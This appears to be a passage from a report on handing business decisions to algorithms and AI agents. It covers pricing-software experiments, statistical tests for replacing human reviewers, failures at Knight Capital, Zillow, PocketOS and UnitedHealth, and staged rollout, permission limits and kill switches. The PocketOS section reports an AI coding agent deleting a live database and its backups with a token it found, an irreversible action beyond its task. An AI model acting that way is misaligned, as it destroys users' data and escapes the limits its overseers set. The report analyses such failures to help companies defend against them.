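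*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could choose whether to use such pricing software. Two firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, each sold 30 units and earned 120. A firm that undercut its rival by charging 3 sold all 60 units and earned 180, but only for one round.

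The software had played against other software and learned to prevent this. It charged 4 as long as both firms had done so in the previous round. If the rival undercut it, the software dropped its price to 1 and returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. A rival that undercut it and then charged 1 in the next round earned 180 + 30 = 210 over the two rounds, but would have earned 240 by charging 4 in both. Two firms using the software therefore kept prices at the maximum.

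The researchers assigned 100 participants to each of three conditions and had them play five games of many rounds. In the first, they set all prices themselves. In the second, they could hand over pricing for a whole game, and 53% did so on average. In the third, they could ask for recommendations and override them, and 82% did so. The table gives average market prices, calculated from the paper's regressions.

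| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| People set prices | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Full delegation available | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recommendations available | 2.1 | 2.2 |

People without the software gradually learned to keep prices high. Those who could use it often undercut it or overrode its advice. That set off the low-price punishment, and many never returned to the high price. In the last game, the software lowered prices in both conditions. The paper's summary presents this as the general result, but across all five games, prices under full delegation were not clearly different from those people set by themselves.

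Overrides here cost the firms money and helped their customers. A company that judged overrides only by their effect on its own profit would try to stop them. Petrol stations with automatic pricing probably resemble the cases in which both players delegated fully, where the price always stayed at 4.

### Tests for replacing a particular decision-maker

*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing averages can make people look worse than a machine even when no individual is worse. A refund reviewer can be described by the share of invalid claims she refuses and the share of valid claims she refuses. A stricter reviewer refuses a larger share of both. A machine can be set to any level of strictness, so its pairs of rates form a curve.

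Averaging the results of reviewers who differ only in strictness can make a machine look better than them when it is not. Suppose the machine can be set to refuse 50% of invalid claims and 5% of valid ones, or 80% and 20%, or 95% and 50%. A lenient reviewer matches the first setting exactly, and a strict one matches the last. On average, the two reviewers refuse 72.5% of invalid claims and 27.5% of valid ones. If the machine also refused 27.5% of valid claims, it would refuse about 84% of invalid ones, so it would appear to beat the reviewers by 11 points.

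Feng and colleagues therefore compare each person with the machine separately, and allow for luck. One version of their test works like this:

1. Estimate the person's two rates from past cases with known answers.
2. Work out the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced those results.
3. Look for a machine setting that is better on both rates than everything in that range.
4. Replace the person only if there is one.

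Suppose a reviewer has decided 400 claims, of which 40 were invalid. She refused 70% of the invalid claims and 5% of the valid ones. The machine can refuse 80% of invalid claims and 4% of valid ones. With so few invalid claims, the true rate at which she refuses them could be anywhere from 52% to 88%, so the retailer should keep her. If she had the same rates across 4,000 claims, that range would narrow to between 64% and 76%, and the range for her wrongful refusals to between 4.1% and 5.9%. The test would then favour replacing her, because the machine's rates would be better than any in her ranges.

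The researchers applied a less cautious version of the test to Chinese doctors who assessed the risk of abnormal births before pregnancy. The algorithm outperformed 46.1% of them. Replacing only those doctors' judgements with the algorithm's raised the share of risky pregnancies detected by 46.6% and cut false alarms by 10.1%. A lender would first need a way to deal with selective labels, because it cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, whereas a pregnancy has an outcome whatever the doctor predicted. The test also assumes that each person weighs missed risks against false alarms in the same way in every case. A reviewer who is deliberately gentler with vulnerable customers might therefore fail it.

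The retailer could also test whether a reviewer has information that the model lacks. It could find 100 pairs of claims that the model can't distinguish, where the reviewer paid one and refused the other, and where an audit later found exactly one to be invalid. By guessing, she would have refused the invalid claim in about 50 pairs. If she refused it in 65, she was very probably using information that the model lacked, and the retailer would lose that information by replacing her.

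In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used a test of this kind on university advisers who worked with an algorithm's warnings about struggling students. Five of the 20 types of help that advisers could record passed the test. The researchers also proved that records alone can't show that such expertise causes better results, because help may go to students who would have done well anyway. A company can use the test to find reviewers worth keeping in a trial, but it still needs the trial to learn whether their expertise improves results.

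### What the successful cases have in common

The car lender, the firms with the hiring test and the recruitment firm each made one kind of decision thousands of times. They could also measure the outcomes, which were defaults, profits or whether a worker stayed. A company can quickly learn whether a hiring test works when many workers leave within three months. Learning whether a test works for senior managers would take years, and by then the job might have changed.

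Conditions also have to stay fairly stable. Feng and colleagues cite stability, plentiful data and reliable outcomes as reasons to trust their comparison. Khoei observes that many car lenders still rely mainly on people despite the evidence for automation. One possible reason is that a model trained in ordinary years may fail in a shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when past borrowers are a poor guide to present ones. A trial during calm years would not measure the value of keeping experienced underwriters for such a period.

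Refund claims easily meet the first condition. They meet the second only if the retailer investigates some of the claims it refuses, and they may stop meeting the third if fraudsters adapt. None of these trials let a language model make the final decision. The evidence for full automation in lending comes from a system launched in 2013, and in the interview trials people still chose whom to hire.

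### Which results reach publication

Companies decide whether researchers see their records, and those with successful systems have more reason to share them. If 40 companies each test a system that makes no difference, about one will find a significant improvement by chance and about one a significant decline, at the usual 5% significance level. If only the company that found an improvement allows publication, the system will appear to work.

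Hoffman and colleagues note that firms often adopt a technology because they expect to benefit from it, so other firms might gain less from the same test.

Journals further select which studies get published. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, *Management Science* chose 39 papers from 319 submissions, and eight of the 39 used field experiments. The rejected papers may have had many faults besides uninteresting results, but readers can't tell how many careful trials found no effect.

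Jabarian and Henkel registered their study in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable outcomes. The recruitment firm had no part in their analysis or their decision to publish. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist and agreed a five-year research partnership with it. This doesn't undermine the random assignment, but it makes replication by researchers with no ties to the firm more valuable.

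## What reported failures show about causes

Companies can choose whether to publish a successful trial, but they often can't hide a large failure. Regulators investigate, investors sue and customers complain, and the resulting documents can show how one fault led to another. But the people who write these accounts usually have something at stake, so a company may prefer to blame the market and a customer may prefer to blame a supplier.

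### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because its order-routing software kept trading after it had already filled customers' orders. The software contained no learned component, but like today's AI agents it acted quickly and without approval. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, which describe this sequence:

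1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 staff moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent out orders. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
4. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started the old code, which no longer had a working counter.
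5. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The missed server set off the failure, but it would have done no harm if Knight had deleted the old code years earlier. Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

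Once trading began, nothing stopped it automatically. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders. By the end, Knight had net positions of about $6.65 billion, which would have passed $2 million in under a second if they grew at a steady rate. The main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

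While the system was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. This made things worse, because those servers then ran Power Peg too. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute and later paid a $12 million penalty, the SEC announced. The SEC concluded that a check by a second technician, or monitoring that included the emails, could have prevented the failure. People could not have approved each trade at nearly 1,500 trades a second, but an automatic stop would have limited the loss whatever had caused the unwanted orders.

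Knight had also missed an earlier chance to add one. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Zillow Offers and the changing housing market

Zillow runs property websites known for their automated estimates of home values. In 2018 it also began buying homes, renovating them and reselling them, under the name Zillow Offers. To set an offer, it had to forecast the home's sale price three to six months later.

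On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by about $304 million. Rich Barton, its chief executive, told investors that the company had planned to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth.

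Barton blamed changed conditions. The company had tested its plan on historical data, but the pandemic first froze the housing market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate. He added that it would be naive to assume nothing similar would happen again.

Rapid growth made the forecasting errors more expensive. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. A shortage of renovation workers also delayed resales, which left the company exposed to price changes for longer. When Zillow decided to close the business, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had already contracted to buy. Zillow Group later reported that its homes division lost $881 million before tax in 2021, a figure that includes running costs as well as pricing mistakes.

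Investors who sued the company allege that the problems began instead when managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, because Zillow was falling behind its competitors and wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month. A judge summarised their claims in a ruling that Zillow Group (2026) attached to an appeal. According to those claims, purchases more than doubled in a quarter, and Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand were responsible. Zillow also allegedly cut contractors' pay, which led many to turn down work and added to the renovation backlog.

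No court has established that these allegations are true. The rulings concerned whether investors could sue as a group. The Supreme Court refused on 5 October to hear Zillow's appeal on that question (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). Bishop (*Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping*, 2026) reported later that month that Zillow would pay $212.5 million to settle, if the court approves.

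Both explanations could be partly right. The swing from a 5.76% gain to a loss of 5% to 7% is 11 to 13 percentage points, so raising offers by at most 7% can't account for all of it. But if managers did raise the offers, retraining the model would not have fixed the problem. A firm limit on the number of unsold homes would have reduced the loss in either case.

### How an unbiased valuation model can lose money

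A company that buys homes this way can overpay even if its model is right on average and the market is stable. Suppose a firm makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $400,000. Half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so the average error is zero. Sellers accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones.

| | Offers | Accepted | Error per home | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
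| 5% too high | 50 | 40 | +$20,000 | $800,000 |
| 5% too low | 50 | 10 | −$20,000 | −$200,000 |
| All | 100 | 50 | | $600,000 |

The firm overpays by $12,000 per home on the 50 it buys, or 3%. More generally, if errors are equally likely to be +e or −e, and sellers accept a share h of the high offers and a share l of the low ones, the average overpayment is

e × (h − l)/(h + l).

The overpayment depends on how the two acceptance rates compare, so a firm that buys few homes can overpay by even more. Barton said that Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. If sellers accepted 18% of the high offers and 2% of the low ones, the firm would also buy 10% of the homes and would overpay by 4%.

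Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the deals that go through are disproportionately bad for the side with less information. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* that adverse selection limits this kind of business. Sellers want a fast sale, but a fast offer leaves less time to value the home accurately. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, explains on a Columbia Business School page that sellers accept about 3% less on average to avoid an ordinary sale. The overpayment in the example would use up that entire discount. He adds that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract owners of problem homes.

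A company that tests its model on a random sample of homes won't find this problem, because the model's errors average zero across that sample. To find it, the company has to compare the prices it paid with the values of the homes it bought.

### The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before anyone had recovered the data.

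According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when its login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. This required a token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions throughout the account. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

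The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

A few days later, Railway confirmed in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account and that the deletion took effect immediately. Customers who took the same action on Railway's website, by contrast, had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data from separate backups it kept at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

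Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit one to a single project, or even to the test environment, though he accepted that Railway had not made this option obvious. A token restricted to the test environment should have kept the agent away from the live database. When some critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to the Australian technology publication Information Age. This makes little difference for security, because an agent that can read a token can use it.

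The first fault was the agent's decision to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. That mistake became a crisis because the token had broad permissions and the deletion took effect immediately. Crane's setup included written rules against destructive actions, but written instructions can't block an agent from acting. A narrower token would have prevented the immediate deletion, as would a 48-hour delay, which Railway has since added.

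Much of the press coverage focused on a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. This is weak evidence about the cause because the agent wrote it afterwards, when asked for an explanation, and a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. The token's permissions and the missing delay are better established because Railway confirmed them against its interest.

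### A disputed case about nursing care

Knight, Zillow and PocketOS had a strong reason to notice their failures because they bore much of the loss. But when a system wrongly denies someone a service, the company may save money, and the error can be hard to prove.

In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the health insurer UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The estates allege that UnitedHealth relied on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care too early, and that it pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

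The complaint's most widely quoted figure is that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are overturned. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the figures are consistent with any error rate from about 0.2% to almost 100%. They don't support the 90% error rate that some reports gave for the software.

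This is the selective labels problem again. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials as a whole. But some patients with equally strong cases may have been too ill to appeal. A reversal can also be based on medical records that the insurer didn't have at first, and it doesn't show whether the software, staff or both caused the denial.

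In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors made coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept to that. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

If these reports are true, the first fault was treating a prediction of the average patient's stay as a target for each patient. The problem grew because few people appealed, and doctors' independent judgement should have stopped it. Families had to pay for care themselves or go without it.

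### Five kinds of cause

These failures involve five causes that are likely to matter in other automated decision systems. The table labels a cause "alleged" if it rests only on plaintiffs' claims.

| Cause | Knight Capital | Zillow Offers | PocketOS | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | – | Buying more homes (alleged) | – | Matching the predicted stay (alleged) |
| Changed conditions | New code reactivated old code | Home prices moved in unexpected ways | Agents began using tools built for engineers | – |
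| People adapting to the system | – | Sellers could pick out offers that were too high | – | – |
| Too much access | The router could trade past the firm's limits | – | A token for web addresses could delete data | – |
| No one responsible | Nobody had the job of reading the warning emails | – | The founder thought his suppliers' safeguards protected him | Staff deferred to the prediction (alleged) |

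A wrong target is the hardest of these causes to fix with a better model. If a company rewards staff for buying more homes, they may use a more accurate valuation only to work out how far they must raise the offer. The refund desk would have the same problem if the retailer judged its system by how little it paid out, since the easiest way to reduce payouts is to refuse honest customers.

Past data becomes a poor guide when conditions change or when people adapt to a system, but the two problems call for different responses. In a housing shock, a company can stop buying until prices settle. Fraudsters who have found a weakness are targeting the company deliberately, so they will come back after a pause and look for another weakness when the company fixes the first. The evidence for adaptation at Zillow is indirect because it comes from research on the industry as a whole. Nobody has published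 how much of Zillow's loss came from sellers choosing the offers that were too high.

Excess access affects the size of a loss more than its likelihood. Agents and technicians often make small mistakes, and most do little damage. The mistake at PocketOS became serious because one token gave access to the live database, and the one at Knight became serious because the router could spend billions of dollars. Excess access is one of the easier causes to address because a company can limit access without predicting the next mistake.

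The lack of a responsible person took a different form in each case. Knight sent its warnings to a group in which nobody was assigned to respond. Crane, Cursor and Railway each controlled part of the setup at PocketOS, but nobody had checked how the parts worked together. Teams of coding agents in the sepsis experiment had a similar problem. Which of several companies should pay for such a failure is a legal question, and the company held liable may not be the one that could most easily have prevented it.

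The cause assigned to a failure also depends on whose account one accepts. Zillow's failure counts as a case of changed conditions under Barton's explanation, but as a case of a wrong target under the investors'. Another company that accepted Barton's explanation would improve its forecasts, while one that accepted the investors' would change what it rewards its managers for.

### What case reports leave out

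The most important number missing from reports of failures is how many decisions went well. If one refund system has three reported failures in a million decisions and another has one in 10,000, the second failed over 30 times as often. The router that failed at Knight normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so it must have processed a very large number of orders correctly. The SEC had no reason to count them, because it was investigating whether Knight had adequate controls.

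Case reports also don't show how many failures stayed private. Suppose that in one year, 50 retailers each let a system decide 120,000 refund claims, and three serious failures reach the news. If every serious failure reaches the news, the rate is one in 2 million claims. If only one in 100 does, the rate is one in 20,000.

Failures are more likely to become public when they are sudden, expensive or strange, or when many people notice at once. Fortune described how Cursor's customer support bot invented a policy to explain why users were being logged out. Word spread quickly among software developers, some of whom reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. But a customer who is wrongly refused a refund has no easy way to find others in the same position, so a system could make that mistake for years without appearing in the news.

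People also tend to report an error as a failure only when it costs money. Zillow's unexpectedly high profit in the second quarter of 2021 and its later loss both came from its inability to forecast prices. Anyone studying only the loss would miss the earlier evidence that the forecasts were unreliable.

Knowing the outcome can make a cause look more obvious than it was. Power Peg's broken code sat on Knight's servers for seven years without causing harm, and other brokers may have had similar code that never ran. To learn how much a missing check raises the risk, researchers would need to compare companies with and without the check, including those where nothing went wrong. Case reports also rarely compare AI agents with people doing the same work. Engineers delete databases by mistake too, but those mistakes seldom make international news, so a count of AI failures isn't enough to conclude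 that agents are worse than people.

A well-documented case can prove that a particular chain of events is possible. One case of an agent reaching the live database is enough to refute a claim that this could never happen. Cases also reveal combinations of events that a test designer might not think of, such as an emergency fix that spreads the fault to seven more servers.

### What incident databases add and miss

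Several organisations collect reports of AI failures so that others can search and compare them. The AI Incident Database groups press articles about the same event, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. A company planning to give an agent access to its database can use these collections to find out what has gone wrong elsewhere and which kinds of failure keep happening at different companies.

However, these collections depend heavily on the press, so they share its gaps and mistakes. They contain few near misses and few failures that a company found and fixed privately. Many articles about one event can also look like stronger evidence than they are. The early stories about PocketOS mostly retold Crane's post, so five of them were closer to one independent source than to five, much like votes from models with correlated errors.

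Incident records can also contain mistakes. One article in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although that Friday was 24 April. More seriously, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss, but omits that Railway recovered the data. Anyone who used that entry to estimate the harm from AI agents would count a permanent loss that did not happen.

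## Tests and limits that reduce the risk

A retailer can reduce the harm from refund-system failures it can't foresee by introducing the system in stages, so that early faults affect few customers, and by limiting how much any one fault costs.

### From past claims to full authority

The retailer first runs the whole system on past claims that the models did not train on and whose right answers it knows. It does this in a test copy, where the agent can use the payment software but no money moves. This lets the retailer reject a bad system at little expense. But past claims can't show how the system will handle new products or new kinds of fraud. Because of selective labels, the retailer must also investigate a sample of the claims its staff refused.

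The system then runs silently alongside human staff. It decides every new claim, but only the staff's decisions take effect. Staff must not see the system's decisions, because automation bias could lead them to agree with it more than they should. If the system and staff disagree on 600 of 10,000 claims in a month, the retailer investigates all 600. It also investigates a random sample of the claims on which they agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. Silent running works less well for an agent that takes several steps. If the agent decides to ask a customer for a second photograph, the request isn't sent, so the retailer can't see what the agent would have done with the reply.

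In the third stage, the system decides 500 randomly chosen claims a month, each under $200, and its decisions take effect. Because the claims are chosen at random, the retailer can compare the system's cost per claim with the staff's, as the car lender did. The system can be less accurate than the staff as long as its error rate stays below the cost rule's 7% threshold. If its true error rate is 5%, the retailer needs about 900 decisions with known answers, or roughly two months of claims, to have a good chance of showing that the rate is below 7%. This is the first stage in which customers can react to the system's decisions, by complaining or by learning to exploit them.

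| Stage | Decisions that take effect | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past claims | None | Error rate below 7%, no payment to a wrong account | – |
| Silent running | The staff's | Same results on a month of new claims | – |
| Small live share | The system's, on 500 claims a month under $200 | Lower cost per claim than the staff | One payment to a wrong account |
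| Wider authority | The system's, on all claims under $200 that it does not refer | The retailer raises the $200 limit in steps | One payment to a wrong account, or an audited error rate of 7% or more two months running |

The retailer should write down the conditions for withdrawing authority before it starts delegating, because a manager who has already cut the review team has a reason to explain away bad results. The conditions also have to allow for chance. If the true error rate is 5%, a monthly audit of 200 claims will still find a rate of 7% or more about one month in eight, so the table requires two bad months in a row. A clean record on $50 claims is weak evidence about $5,000 claims, since fraudsters put more effort into the larger ones.

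A companion report on managing agents to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends a similar approach. It calls for phased rollout and for approval requirements that loosen only as an agent proves reliable. It also describes an Amazon Web Services scheme in which a system automatically loses autonomy after a security event.

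### How many clean cases a claim needs

Some mistakes, such as paying the wrong account, should almost never happen, and the retailer may see none during testing. That doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After n cases without an error, the retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

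| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 10,000 claims a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | About a day |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 months |
| One in a million | 3 million | 25 years |

A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested, so ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases. The retailer can't discard a failed batch and start again, because a system with an error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing one test of 3,000 claims but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh claims.

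The rule also assumes that somebody would notice an error. If staff spot only 60% of errors, ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes 5,000 cases in which they find none. Suppose the retailer checks 300 of the 9,400 claims on which the staff and the system agreed during silent running, and finds nothing wrong. Up to about 94 of the 9,400 could still be wrong.

A clean test record is less reassuring when mistakes are rare but expensive. Even if a test of 3,000 claims finds no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be nearly one per 1,000. If each mistake costs $50,000, the expected loss could be almost $50 a claim, or almost $500,000 a month at 10,000 claims a month.

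Related cases weaken the evidence too. Suppose the 3,000 claims cover 100 products, with 30 claims each, and the system treats all claims about a product the same way. The retailer has in effect tested 100 cases, so the upper bound is 3%, not 0.1%. It would learn more by testing claims about other products than by testing more claims about these.

The result also applies only to the version that the retailer tested. A supplier's update, a reworded instruction or a new tool can change any of the system's answers, so strictly the count should restart from zero. Few companies could afford to start again after every update. A cheaper approach is to rerun saved claims, investigate every changed answer and go back to letting the system handle only a small share of live claims for a while. If staff have adjusted the system until it gets the saved claims right, they need new ones, because the old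 ones no longer show how it handles unfamiliar cases.

### Testing the whole system

The accuracy of each model does not determine the error rate of the combined system. Suppose the retailer's three models are wrong on 2%, 3% and 2% of claims, and a mistake by any one of them makes the final result wrong. The system is then wrong on 3% of claims if the mistakes overlap as much as possible, and on 7% if they never overlap. If each mistake costs $80, the difference between those two rates is $32,000 a month.

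The true figure can fall outside even that range. If the model that reads the claim gives the amount in cents and the payment agent treats it as dollars, the system pays $8,000 for an $80 claim, even though each component passes its own tests. Component tests also tend to use clean input, while in the live system the fraud model receives whatever the first model extracted, including its mistakes.

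The retailer should therefore test the whole system, with the fixed rules, reviewers and stops in place, by submitting complete claims and checking the resulting payments and messages. Some test claims should be hostile, such as one with a photograph that contains written instructions to approve the refund. Testing single components still helps to find where a fault began.

Guidance for banks and for AI agents supports testing combined models together. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, advises banks to assess the combined risk of their models, including how the models depend on one another and on shared data. Bengio and colleagues advise companies to test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

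### Limits on what the system can do

Narrow permissions address the problem at PocketOS, where an agent found a password that allowed far more than its task required. Bengio and colleagues recommend tying permissions to the current task rather than to the agent. The refund agent would be allowed to make one payment, for one claim, to the card that paid for the order, and the permission would then expire. The payment software has to enforce this limit, because an agent can ignore a written instruction. The companion report cites Anthropic's argument that a company must restrict both the files an agent can change and the networks it can reach, since an agent can use either to get around limits on the other.

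Caps on value and volume limit the loss from unforeseen faults. If the agent confused cents with dollars, it would try to pay out about $2.7 million in a day instead of $26,700. A $200 limit on each payment would block all but the smallest of these refunds, and a $35,000 daily limit would cap the total paid out on the rest. The retailer also needs to limit the number of payments to each customer, because a fraudster can split a large claim into many small ones. Unlike Knight Capital's account limit, these caps must be able to block a payment.

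A cap on payments doesn't protect honest customers whose claims the system wrongly refuses, so the retailer could also cap refusals. For example, once the system has refused 30 claims in a day, further claims could go to a person. Both caps need adjusting for busy periods, because a limit that suits an ordinary week could leave hundreds of valid claims waiting after Christmas.

Fixed rules around the learned components catch mistakes that a company can define exactly. The payment software can block any refund that exceeds the price paid, repeats an earlier refund or matches no order. Persuasive customers can't change the outcome of these rules, so the rules protect against the kind of manipulation that reporters used in Anthropic's shop. They don't detect fake photographs, and they fail if the agent has another way to pay.

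SAFR, a framework Singapore's central bank published in July 2026, puts a check of this kind between each of an agent's decisions and its execution. No action should take effect until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the possible uses.

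A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to find a mistake. If staff take three days to notice a fault, a two-day hold on payments cuts the number made by then from about 1,000 to 333. A one-hour hold would prevent very few of them, so the right length depends on how quickly the company detects faults.

Some actions don't need a delay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter control. Drafting an email, for example, needs less control than sending one. The retailer could hold only cash refunds and issue store credit immediately, since it can cancel the credit until the customer spends it.

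### Stopping the system and working without it

An automatic stop, which Knight lacked, acts before anyone understands the cause of a fault. Bengio and colleagues recommend placing it where the agent cannot disable it. They also describe a "containment ladder" from IBM. Depending on how serious the problem is, the company slows the agent's use of tools, cuts off sensitive resources or, in critical cases, shuts the agent down permanently.

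Stopping a single component can create new problems. If the payment agent stops but another model keeps telling customers that their refunds are on the way, staff will have to deal with hundreds of customers whose promised refunds have not arrived. Stopping a component also does not undo its earlier mistakes. Google Cloud has proposed bundling an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them together, according to the companion report.

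Staff can use logs to find the decisions they need to correct. For each claim, the retailer should record the input, the version and output of every model, the agent's actions and any change a reviewer made. If a faulty update ran from Monday to Thursday, staff can then look through every refusal from those days instead of waiting for customers to complain. The agent should not be able to edit the log, which also needs protection because it contains customers' details.

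A company will hesitate to stop a system if it has no other way to do the work. Reviewing a day's 333 claims at ten minutes each takes about 56 hours, a day's work for seven full-time staff. A retailer with only one reviewer, who can handle 1,000 referred claims a month, would have about 1,400 undecided claims after stopping the system for five days.

During a short stop, it may be cheaper to pay every claim under $200 than to review them. If 4% of claims are invalid, paying them all loses about $1,070 a day, while reviewing them all costs about $1,330. Paying without review would quickly become more expensive if fraudsters found out.

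The retailer should also practise its manual fallback, for example by having people decide a full day's claims every three months. The four days would cost about $5,300 a year in reviews. They would show whether the retailer can find enough reviewers and whether they still have the skills and system access they need.

### Monitoring for distribution shift

The retailer can detect distribution shift most quickly by checking the claims themselves each day, including their average value, the products involved and the share from new customers. But these figures can change for harmless reasons, such as a sale that attracts new customers, and they may not reveal a harmful change, such as more convincing fake photographs.

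The retailer can also run the same 500 saved claims through the system every night. If many of the answers change, the software has probably changed, perhaps because a supplier updated a model without notice. This test can't detect a change in customers, because the saved claims stay the same.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps information between tasks may stop behaving as it did when the company approved it. Clearing its memory after each claim removes much of this risk. Bengio and colleagues also recommend monitoring the agent independently instead of relying on its own reports.

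Outcomes are the best evidence of accuracy, but they often arrive late. The retailer may not learn that a claim was false until the warehouse opens the returned parcel or the carrier finishes an investigation. If this takes 60 days, the system will have decided another 20,000 claims by then.

Incomplete outcomes are still useful if the retailer compares claims of the same age. Suppose it normally pays 100 false claims a month and discovers 40 of them within 30 days. If it has discovered 60 of June's false claims after 30 days, June's total is probably about 150. Comparing those 60 with an earlier month's final total of 100 would wrongly suggest an improvement. This method can fail if a new type of fraud takes longer to discover than earlier types.

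The retailer can also get answers faster by paying to investigate a random sample of claims, including refused ones, at $20 each. If it checked 200 a month and the share of invalid claims doubled from 4% to 8%, the number in the sample would rise from about eight to about 16, so the retailer would probably notice within a month or two. A lender can't do this, because no investigation can establish today whether a borrower will repay next year. It has to rely on early signs such as missed first payments, and cap its lending so that it could survive a year of undetected mistakes.

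### The cost of false alarms and delays

Any alarm sensitive enough to catch a fault will sometimes go off when there is no fault. Suppose the system normally refuses 5% of claims, or about 17 a day, and a fault makes it refuse more honest customers, raising refusals to 8%, or about 27 a day. The retailer could stop the system on any day when refusals reach 25, or wait until they reach 29.

| Refusals that trigger a stop | False alarms a year | Average time to detect the fault |
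|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 11 | 1.5 days |
| 29 | About 1 | 2.9 days |

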